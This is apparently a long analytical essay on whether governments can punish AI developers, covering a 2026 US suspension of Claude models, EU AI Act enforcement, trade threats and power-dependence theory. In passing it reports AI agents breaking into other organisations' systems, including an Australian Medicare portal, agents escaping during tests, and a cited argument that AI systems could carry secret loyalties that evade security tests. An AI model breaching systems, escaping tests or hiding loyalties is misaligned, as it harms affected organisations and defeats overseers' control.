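Anthropic received the US government's order to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, after 11 p.m. in Brussels, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost both models without warning. So did customers who used them through the big cloud platforms, and some companies' work stopped partway through a task. Woodward and Rogoyski write that customers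 usually had no claim for breach of contract, because Anthropic was obeying the law.

Americans also lost access to the models, but some regained Mythos 5 sooner. On 26 June the US government let a set of US organisations use it again. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its international partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

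The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept running throughout. But foreign governments were worried that Washington had published no criteria for the order and had initially made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The order proves that the United States can cut off a country within hours, but since its target was Anthropic, it doesn't prove that the United States would cut off a country for punishing an American company.

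That possibility makes enforcement threats less credible. In the earlier game, a government with a second supplier faced a loss of 10 from disruption and punished to stop a harm of 15. If it also sees a 25% chance of American retaliation that would add a loss of 40, its expected loss rises to 20, and it no longer punishes. The second supplier may also be a poor substitute if it is American, because the same order could stop both. Rival models may even run on the same company's cloud, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

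In other ways, a country that imports its AI is freer than the United States to enforce its rules, because if the developers stopped investing, growth would suffer mostly elsewhere. If its government offices don't use a company's models much, it may have as little to lose from any disruption as the American states that sued OpenAI.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the European Commission relied on developers' goodwill to examine their models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model and that Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. A Commission spokesman said that the EU would ensure access to Mythos, if necessary, once those powers began.

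The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Its AI Office can now demand documents from providers, evaluate the models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

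The European Commission began in late August by asking leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on sale. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These requests are binding, and a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

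After OpenAI and Anthropic answered its earlier questions, the Commission sent them more on 6 November about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents happened, which affected Europe, and what the companies have changed since.

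The Commission was still gathering information in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined an AI developer or restricted a model under the Act by early December. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

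Fear of Washington could explain the caution, but so could uncertainty about the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests.

Four months is also a short time for the Commission. It opened its case against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest platforms, in March 2024 and imposed a fine 28 months later. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early penalties, argues that the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). At the Commission's usual pace, an AI fine is unlikely before 2028.

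### Fines on Google and threats of tariffs

The Commission's treatment of large American technology companies offers better evidence, because the Commission has already punished several of them. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers. The next day Trump demanded that the EU cancel its fines on American companies. He promised "substantial" tariffs and a trade investigation under Section 301, an American law against unfair foreign practices.

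New American tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect the same day, but they were not a response to the fine. They covered 60 trading partners and followed earlier investigations, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*.

The threats have had different effects in different cases:

| Measure | American pressure | Known change |
|---|---|---|
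| Canada's tax on digital services, June 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| EU fine of €2.95 billion on Google, September 2025 | Trade talks over car tariffs were under way | The Commission reportedly delayed the fine by four days |
| EU fine of €120 million on X, December 2025 | Washington banned a former EU commissioner and four others from entering the country | None |
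| EU fine of €890 million on Google, July 2026 | Trump threatened tariffs and an investigation | None |

Canada is the clearest case of a government giving in, although it gave up a tax rather than a penalty. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the EU's trade commissioner had raised concerns about the Google fine, which explains the delay. The official reason for the entry bans that followed the X fine was alleged censorship of Americans, so a link to the fine is plausible but unproven.

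The European Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026, a risky moment because Trump was about to decide on the new tariffs. It had fined the Chinese company Alibaba earlier that week. Sofokleous10.gr's *Το ευρωπαϊκό πρόστιμο 890 εκατ. ευρώ στη Google απειλεί με «θύελλα»* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said a partner's dislike of EU law would not make the EU hold back. Officials denied that the timing was related to tariffs.

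It is harder to tell whether fear made the fine smaller. The fine was 0.22% of Alphabet's annual turnover, while the law allows 10%. The Commission's 2018 fine over Google's Android system was more than 4% of Alphabet's turnover at the time. But Alphabet has since grown about fourfold, the Android offence had lasted for years, and the Commission imposed that fine under a different law. Fines under the Digital Markets Act have not shrunk. Apple paid €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, according to Radio Svoboda's *Трамп пригрозил ЕС новыми пошлинами после миллиардного штрафа Google*, though Trump was threatening tariffs then too.

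The order to change its conduct may matter more to Google than the fine. Engadget's *Europe hits Google with $1 billion fine for boxing-out rivals* reports that the company had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties. The penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For Alphabet that is about €55 million a day, so 16 days of delay at that rate would cost as much as the original fine.

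### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia lacks the leverage that the EU gets from the size of its market. An OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and a hearing in October 2026 dealt with the incident. It is unclear whether any sanction followed, so the case is poor evidence that Australia can punish a foreign AI developer, or that it is afraid to.

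A hearing on its own puts little pressure on a company. In July, a committee of the European Parliament invited Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent a member of its technical staff instead. A Dutch member concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe", according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

Australian law does allow stronger measures. A company that seriously violates people's privacy risks a penalty of A$50 million or more, and the law covers foreign companies that do business in the country. But regulators would have to establish what the agent did with personal information and whether OpenAI is responsible. They have also been slow. A court imposed the first penalty under the privacy law in October 2025, when it ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a hack in February 2022.

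In December 2025, OpenAI agreed with NextDC, an Australian data-centre operator, to plan a A$7 billion site in Sydney. Ministers who want that investment might hesitate to impose a large penalty on OpenAI, but no evidence connects the project to the Medicare case.

Australia has made American technology companies obey its laws before. In December 2025 it banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep them out. The platforms closed about 4.7 million accounts within weeks. The closures hardly disrupted the government, whereas losing an AI model that its offices use would disrupt it more.

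### What importing countries can still threaten

The main threat available to countries without leading AI firms is to close their markets. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and age checks. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and few Italian offices can have relied on it.

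The size of the market limits the size of a credible fine. A hypothetical developer with annual sales of €20 billion and a 30% profit margin would earn €1.2 billion a year in the EU if the EU accounted for a fifth of its sales. It would rather pay a €600 million fine than leave. A country that accounted for 1% of sales would bring in only €60 million of profit a year. The same fine would wipe out ten years of that profit, and the company would probably leave unless it feared that other countries would copy the fine.

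A government also needs a way to collect fines. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so the government has to reach money, property or staff on its own territory. In 2024, X closed its Brazilian office after a judge threatened to arrest its representative. Brazil's Supreme Court then blocked the platform and took about $3.3 million from the accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. X paid its fines, appointed a new representative and was back online after 39 days. AI companies can also withdraw their staff from a country, but they can't easily serve paying customers there without leaving some money that its courts can seize.

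Countries that act together offer a larger market, and a company that leaves one of them may have to leave them all. The most developed example is the EU, which since 2023 has had an "anti-coercion instrument" that lets it answer economic pressure with tariffs or with limits on foreign services and on foreign access to public contracts. The EU did not use it in the instrument's first two years. Using it requires a large majority of member states, some of which export far more to the United States than others.

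Wider cooperation is still mostly at the proposal stage. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety on 1 December 2026. Hungary has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. That would help regulators who now learn of incidents from newspapers, but only if the United States or the companies agreed.

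### Running models at home

A country can also prepare to do without a foreign AI service. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, and anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch that copy off remotely, though a government could still block access to later versions.

Building a rival to the leading models would be a far larger project. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The EU plans four or five centres of about that size. Together they would have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single data centre belonging to SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. The cost of training a leading model has also multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, so a country would have to keep spending more to keep up.

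Running an existing model for essential public services is much cheaper, at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars by the same estimate. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, 2,000 chips would cost $60 million to $100 million and need about 3 megawatts. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a server with eight of the largest current chips, so 2,000 chips could run about 250 copies.

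Such a model may well be good enough for reading benefit claims, but for cyber defence it is clearly weaker than the best American ones. British and American government testers ran models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models got to 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

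The fallback creates new dependencies. Most countries import the chips, and about 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. China could stop publishing its best models. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese models, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep copies of the model files.

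The fallback helps enforcement only if it is ready before the offence. If the benefits office has already tested an open-weight model on its own claims and connected it to the payment system, it could switch within days rather than a year. A regulator could then suspend the foreign supplier without stopping the office's work. But the fallback would not protect the country's carmakers from an American tariff, and a government that fears the tariff more than the disruption might still decide not to penalise the supplier.

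## What do AI firms need from governments in return?

A government with a tested fallback would lose less in a break with an AI company. The company would lose something too, possibly much more, because it needs electricity, chips, foreign engineers and courts that enforce its contracts, and some government has a say over each of these.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offers a simple way to compare the two sides. Emerson, a sociologist, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group, so it means little to call a company powerful without specifying over whom. For two parties, A and B, his rule is

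$$P_{AB}=D_{BA},\qquad P_{BA}=D_{AB}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. B depends more on A the more it wants what A provides, and less the more easily it can get it elsewhere, taking into account the time and money the alternative would require. The benefits office in the earlier example depends heavily on its AI supplier, because it has to read claims and would need a year to switch. The supplier hardly depends on the office if it has a thousand other customers.

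If two parties depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but Emerson points out that each can still get the other to do things it would normally resist. A government and a company that need each other badly may both give way a good deal, on different matters.

The economist Albert Hirschman had applied a similar idea to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The economic historian Barry Eichengreen singles out its "influence effect", by which a dominant state arranges its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. If trade between them had stopped, both countries would have lost the same shipments, but only Bulgaria would have suffered badly.

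In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman added a point he thought he had left out earlier, that the weaker side often pays far more attention to the relationship because it has so much at stake. He argued that it may therefore work harder to escape than the stronger side works to keep control. A chipmaker waiting for an export licence, for example, can have its chief executive work on the application, while the official who decides has hundreds of others.

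The timing of each side's losses matters as well as their total. Suppose a company switches off a service, so the state loses 10 a week and the company loses 4 a week in sales. The state responds by refusing permits for new data centres. The refusal costs the company nothing for the first 26 weeks, while it finishes the centres it has already started, and then an extra 20 a week. Over a year the company loses 728 and the state 520, but the company's total only overtakes the state's after about 37 weeks. Few ministers would hold out that long while unread claims piled up.

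### What a state can withhold

| What an AI company needs | How fast withdrawal would hurt | Could another state supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for existing data centres | Within days, once backup fuel runs out | No, the buildings can't move |
| Permits and grid connections for new ones | After months or years | Yes, many could |
| New chips | After months, as growth stalls | Hardly, since a few allied states control the supply |
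| Licences to export chips or models | At once | No |
| Visas for researchers | Over months or years | Yes, if staff will work in an office abroad |
| Property and contract law | At once, if courts stopped protecting the company | Only for assets and contracts abroad |
| Favourable copyright rules | After years of lawsuits, then suddenly | For training a model, but not for selling it at home |
| Protection from theft and spying | Unpredictably | Allies could help in part |
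| Access to investors | Within days for a listed company | In part |
| Public contracts | Over months | In part |

Governments can withhold few of the things AI firms need as punishment for an unrelated offence. A planning authority that refused a permit because the developer had hidden a failed safety test would probably lose in court. Companies need courts and contract law most, but a government that denied them to one company would frighten other investors in the country. The Pentagon could withdraw its contract with Anthropic more easily, but Anthropic lost very little revenue as a result.

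Officials may also be reluctant to use the powers they have. Environmental lawyers accused Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, of running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre without permits. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15. Vernon's obsolescing bargain implies that the county would be tougher on xAI because the data centre couldn't move, but local politicians wanted the investment.

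Copyright claims could hurt an AI firm more than losing a government contract. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. The company settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so in theory Anthropic could have owed $75 billion. Japan has looser rules on training, but a company that trains its model there still has to obey American law when it sells the model to Americans.

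AI firms will probably need more protection from theft as their models become more valuable. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, concluded that AI companies could not yet withstand the most capable state hackers and would need help from national security agencies to do so. A government would be unwise to withhold that help to punish a firm, because a hostile state might steal the firm's models.

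Restricting visas works too slowly to be much of a threat. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. Large AI companies can pay the fee or employ the engineers in London or Toronto.

Export licences have the fastest effect. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, whose chips train and run most leading models, that it would indefinitely need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected this to cost $5.5 billion in one quarter, according to TRT Global's *Nvidia reia vânzarea cipurilor H20 către China*. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue.

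The restriction didn't last. Two former employees told The New York Times that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had once considered government affairs trivial (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*). He now travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and sought allies in the White House. Within days of an Oval Office meeting in July, Nvidia said that the administration was changing course. Huang's effort fits Hirschman's point about attention, but Mukherjee (2025) notes in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* that officials linked the reversal to a deal with China over rare earth magnets. The United States may have dropped the restriction partly because it depended on China for those magnets.

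Trump also considered breaking up Nvidia, as he told an audience that included Huang in July 2025, according to Mint's *Donald Trump admits he wanted an Nvidia breakup*. He praised Huang and said he had wanted to "get them a little competition", but his aides had told him that a breakup would be very hard and that rivals would need years to catch up. In Emerson's terms, the government had no acceptable alternative to Nvidia.

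### What a company can withhold

An AI company can withdraw its service, move away or postpone investment. Withdrawing a service hurts the customer at once, but the company loses its fees, may owe damages for breach of contract and gives other customers a reason to look for a second supplier.

Holding back a new product costs a company less than withdrawing an existing one. In 2024 Apple kept its new AI features off iPhones in the EU and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act. That summer Meta refused to release a new model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulators. Neither company had to switch off anything Europeans were already paying for. The EU kept its law, and Apple released the features in the EU in the spring of 2025.

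An American developer's threat to relocate abroad is weaker than the ease of copying a model suggests. The company would still want to sell to Americans, and it would need American permission to buy many of the best chips abroad. Since the June 2026 order against two Claude models, a developer that announced it was leaving also could not be sure of taking its best model with it. Moving to another American state avoids these obstacles, so a state such as Delaware has more reason than the federal government to worry about developers leaving.

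Postponing investment harms the company least in the short run, and the company can do it without making an open threat. Charles Lindblom, who described the privileged position of business, argued in a 1982 essay, *The Market as Prison*, that business doesn't have to conspire to punish a government for an unwelcome policy. In his account, managers who expect lower profits invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials who foresee this abandon the policy before any company complains.

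An AI developer acting alone has less of this power, because if it puts off a data centre, rivals may take its place in the queue for chips and grid connections. Governments face the most pressure when a policy lowers all developers' expected profits at once, so a penalty for one company's offence should provoke less pressure than a new tax on the industry.

### When a state can tax capital without losing it

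In 1988 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a formal model to test Lindblom's argument, which suggests that any government that takes more from business will get less investment. They found that this need not be true. In their model, a government with the right taxes and transfers could divide consumption between workers and owners almost however it liked, and private investment would continue.

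A simplified example shows how. A company can spend 100 on servers that will bring in 110 a year later. The government taxes its profits at 40% but lets it deduct the whole cost of the servers at once. The deduction saves the company 40 in tax, so the servers really cost it 60. After tax, the 110 is worth 66. The company still earns 10% on what it spent, just as it would without the tax. If I is the investment, R the revenue it brings and t the tax rate, then

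$$\frac{(1-t)R}{(1-t)I}=\frac{R}{I}$$

The tax rate doesn't affect whether the investment is worth making, even at 80%, because the government in effect pays part of the cost and takes the same share of the revenue. This holds only if the company has enough other profit to use the deduction, which many AI developers don't yet have, and can't book the 110 in another country.

The result fails if companies expect the tax increase. Suppose the rate is 20% today but everyone expects 40% next year. Buying the servers now costs the company 80 after the deduction and brings in only 66, a loss of 14. If it waits until the new rate applies, the servers cost 60 and still bring in 66. So companies postpone their orders, although the new tax will not deter investment once it is in force. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the state may depend on capital in this dynamic sense, because investment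 falls between a policy's announcement and its introduction.

That period never fully ends in a democracy, since an election or a new bill can always change what companies expect. But the argument gives a government a reason to pass a law quickly once it has decided on one. A regulator that spends two years publicly considering new powers alarms investors without deterring anyone. A clear rule with a penalty is less of a problem than a tax, because a company that intends to obey the rule can leave the penalty out of its plans.

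### Where else the company can earn

In October 2008 the American and British governments wanted their large banks to accept public capital, including banks that said they didn't need it. If only the weak banks took the money, everyone would know which ones were weak. The US Treasury offered nine large banks a total of $125 billion, and all nine accepted. In Britain HSBC refused, and the government ended up owning shares only in banks in deep trouble.

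The American government had more power over healthy banks than the British government did. Culpepper and Reinke argue in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* that American banks could not defy their regulators because their future income depended on the American market. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, and its refusal defeated the British plan for the whole industry. Culpepper adds in *The economic footprint of its banks* that the American government's stronger position allowed taxpayers to share in some of the gains when the banks recovered.

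Britain had plenty of legal power over HSBC, whose head office was in London, but it could not take away most of the bank's income. Most governments are in a similar position with the large AI companies, because no single foreign country accounts for much of their sales. The United States is the exception. Alphabet and Microsoft each get about half their revenue there, and Washington can also use export controls to stop sales abroad.

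Woll (2016) gives a different account of the same crisis. She compares bank rescues in several countries and argues that finance was strongest where banks failed to organise a joint solution, because the government then had to pay to save the economy. AI companies could also gain from collective inaction, without threatening anyone. If a regulator wanted to suspend one developer and asked its rivals to supply the hospitals it served, each rival might wait for another to volunteer. The regulator would then have to let the offender keep operating or pay for a replacement itself.

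### Restraint or alliance?

Mutual dependence might make both sides show restraint. When Trump and Musk quarrelled in June 2025, Trump didn't cancel SpaceX's contracts and Musk didn't ground his spacecraft, and each had a lot to lose. But two parties that can hurt each other may also do best by cooperating at someone else's expense. Emerson describes coalitions in which two parties act as one towards a third.

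In the enforcement game, a government with a second supplier faced a disruption of 10 and punished to stop a harm of 15. Suppose that 9 of the 15 falls on foreigners and people with little political influence, and that the government ignores them. It then weighs a harm of only 6 against the disruption of 10, and lets the offence pass. The company escapes punishment because the government ignores most of the harm, not because the company is immune.

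Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 looks at first like such an alliance. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of spying for Beijing. Trump had said earlier that week that the FBI was investigating. On 17 November the board turned down Huang's offer to come back, and its chairman said the directors had accepted his resignation unanimously, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. Over the following weekend Trump publicly called for Huang's return and spoke to him privately. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

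Trump told CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". The board said only that meetings with Huang had satisfied it of his candour and that input from people at "senior levels" of the government had left it confident that he posed no security risk. Okezone's *NVIDIA Tunjuk Kembali Jensen Huang Sebagai CEO* (2026) points out that the board did not name these officials or reveal what they had said. The directors also had commercial reasons to change their minds, since employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang and Nvidia's shares jumped at the news.

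If Trump's account is right, the government showed a good deal of power over the world's leading chipmaker and used that power to help the man who ran the company. Trump gave dependence as his reason, saying that Huang's leadership was necessary for the success of "the American Economy", according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). But personal loyalty may have mattered just as much. At a conference in Washington in October 2025, Huang praised Trump in almost every answer to reporters and said he was proud to help pay for the new White House ballroom, according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is Trump's biggest ally in tech*. Emerson observed that giving someone prestige makes him value the relationship more and takes little from the giver. Trump in turn called Huang a national treasure, as Gândul's *Reacția lui Donald Trump* reports.

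The government's statements about the law are more troubling for enforcement. While Nvidia was still investigating Huang internally, Trump relayed the attorney general's view that the United States had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. A prosecutor who later found such evidence would have to contradict both Trump and the attorney general. This is far from proof that anyone dropped a case. Trump also told Nvidia to keep examining its own compliance with export controls, and Huang was due to testify to congressional committees the following week.

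On 15 November The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen "national champions" in AI, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*). Selected companies could get faster export licences, help with their business abroad and federal financing, according to the Commerce Department's website, as cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. The programme would combine American chips and models into packages for foreign buyers.

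The list could make enforcement easier. A company on it would get licences faster than its competitors and would lose that advantage if removed, and the government could remove one company out of two dozen without stopping any service at home. But the packages would also tie the government's reputation to the companies in them. If an allied government had bought a package on Washington's recommendation, a penalty that interrupted the model would disrupt an ally and embarrass the Commerce Department. The department also enforces the export controls, and it might investigate less closely to avoid that embarrassment.

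An alliance with the whole industry would be hard to maintain, though. Anthropic was reportedly on the list only weeks after the Pentagon had finished removing its products. The companies also want different things from the government. The Commerce Department cannot satisfy both Huang, who has lobbied to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for tighter controls on those sales.

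## Would far more capable AI make its owners harder to punish?

So far, governments have mostly confronted AI companies that had close competitors. If one developer pulled far ahead, a government might need its systems much more and have no substitute for them.

For a suspension that lasts S months, the disruption cost is roughly

$$D = vT + gv(S-T)$$

Here v is the monthly loss while nothing replaces the model, and T is the number of months it takes to switch to a substitute. The substitute may be worse, so a share g of the loss remains after the switch. If switching takes longer than the suspension, D is v times S.

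A much better model would probably raise v, because more offices would use it for more of their work. It would also raise g if competitors had nothing similar. It could raise or lower T. AI systems that write software well could convert an office's programs and records for another supplier within days. But in the earlier example of a 14-month move, the office spent nine months waiting for a security certificate, and faster conversion wouldn't have shortened that wait.

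More capable AI might also leave the officials who investigate and punish the company unable to work without its systems, an effect the formula omits.

### How close the competitors are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

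The leading model changes more often than the leading company. OpenAI's o1, for instance, overtook OpenAI's o1-mini. According to the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four models in a row.

How far the next company is behind the leader matters more for enforcement. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 0.3-point gap is about a week of progress. Google's best model was six points behind, or about five months. The margins of error are several points wide, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead.

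Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that GPT-5.5 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $0.99 per task, compared with $1.78 for Opus. A customer who lost access to Claude that month could apparently have bought a model of similar quality for less, although a general test doesn't measure how well a model reads a particular office's claims.

Open-weight models, which a government can run on its own chips, are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as caught up once it isn't clearly worse, and the lag is six months if it has to score higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies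 don't release all their best models.

Estimates for cyber work are similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as a Claude model from February on narrow tasks, and as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. The lag can also grow, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by anything from four to 14 months since 2023.

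A seven-month lag matters most in cyber defence, because the attacker may have the newer model. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a model seven months behind would trail by 16 points instead of 8.

### Models that never go on sale

These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, and companies have begun to withhold their strongest models. In September 2026 Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that only selected cybersecurity workers got access at first. OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, and Anthropic has limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations.

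*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that insiders have debated using future models only internally. Outsiders can't verify this, but one sign of it is that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

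A model that only its developer uses is easy to suspend, because nobody else's work stops. The state depends more on the model if state agencies are among the few allowed to use it, since it may then find flaws in military software that no public model would find.

Secrecy also makes the state's losses harder to estimate. A regulator may believe that three companies are within weeks of each other when one is a year ahead. Argon's published test results came from Google, and Xataka points out that restricted access left little room for independent checks. Under a voluntary scheme that Trump set up in 2026, developers can give the US government advanced models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). But a scheme tied to release dates may miss a model that its developer never plans to release.

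### When AI helps to build its successor

Mills's sources list AI research among the fields in which internal models have advanced rapidly. Such models could enlarge a company's lead. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A's new model doubles the speed of its research. B gets an equally good model three months later, and its research speeds up just as much. By then A has done what used to be six months of work, so B is behind by six months of work at the old speed, which it can do in three months at the new speed.

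B needs no more time to catch up than before, even though the gap between the two companies' models has grown. It would need more time only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it from following the same path.

Withholding models could also make it harder for competitors to catch up. Developers can train a model partly on a stronger model's answers, but only if they can get them. Xataka reports that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI attributed partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 with safeguards on biology, cybersecurity and the development of AI models. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model without those safeguards. The safeguards may well prevent harm, but they could also keep competitors from using a research tool that Anthropic has.

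A regulator could use this against A by banning it from using its unreleased model for research for three months. That could end A's lead without harming the benefits office. But inspectors would have to check what A's computers were doing, and security officials would object if a foreign developer were close behind.

### One suspension order in two countries

In one hypothetical country, three companies sell models within months of each other. The regulator suspends the largest company's main model for three months because the company hid a failed safety test. Without any substitute, the state and the public would lose 10 a month, in the units of the earlier enforcement game. Most offices have already tested a competitor's model and switch to it in two weeks. That model is slightly worse, so a tenth of the monthly loss remains after the switch. The loss is 5 in the first two weeks and 2.5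 over the rest of the suspension, or 7.5 in all. This is less than the harm of 15 that the order stops, so the regulator's threat to suspend the model is credible.

The suspended company loses customers to its competitors, so it has a strong incentive to repeat the test quickly. But if it served half the market, the other two companies would have to serve twice as many customers within days, and without spare chips they would have to ration their service.

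The competitors also need permission to sell. Two weeks after the US government's June 2026 order against two Claude models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of American partners at the government's request, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. Most customers who had lost Anthropic's best model couldn't get OpenAI's newest one until July.

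In another country, one company is two years ahead of everyone else. Its systems run the tax office, hold the courts' records and draft military plans, and the state has dismissed most of the people who used to do this work. A month without the systems would cost 40, and replacing them would take 14 months. A three-month suspension would therefore cost 120, eight times the harm of 15.

The order might meet obstacles before it took effect. The regulator writes it on the company's software, so unless the state protects its files, the company could learn of the order before she signs it. When the company appeals, the judge needs court records that the order would make unavailable. The tax office warns that it will stop sending assessments, and the generals warn that a hostile neighbour will keep revising its plans when they can't revise theirs. The company offers to repeat the safety test, and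 the ministers accept without needing to be threatened.

The regulator could exempt the state's own systems and suspend service only to private customers. The courts and the tax office would keep working, and the company would lose much of its income, but hospitals and banks would still lose the service. An open-weight fallback would help less than in the country with three suppliers. If the offices could switch to it within two weeks but it prevented only 40% of the loss, a full suspension would still cause a loss of 80, far more than 15.

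### Employees who can't refuse

Obedient AI could let a ruler act without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the heads of an AI company could also use it to seize power. These executives could give their systems secret loyalties that security tests fail to detect, or keep the systems' superhuman hacking and strategy skills for their own use.

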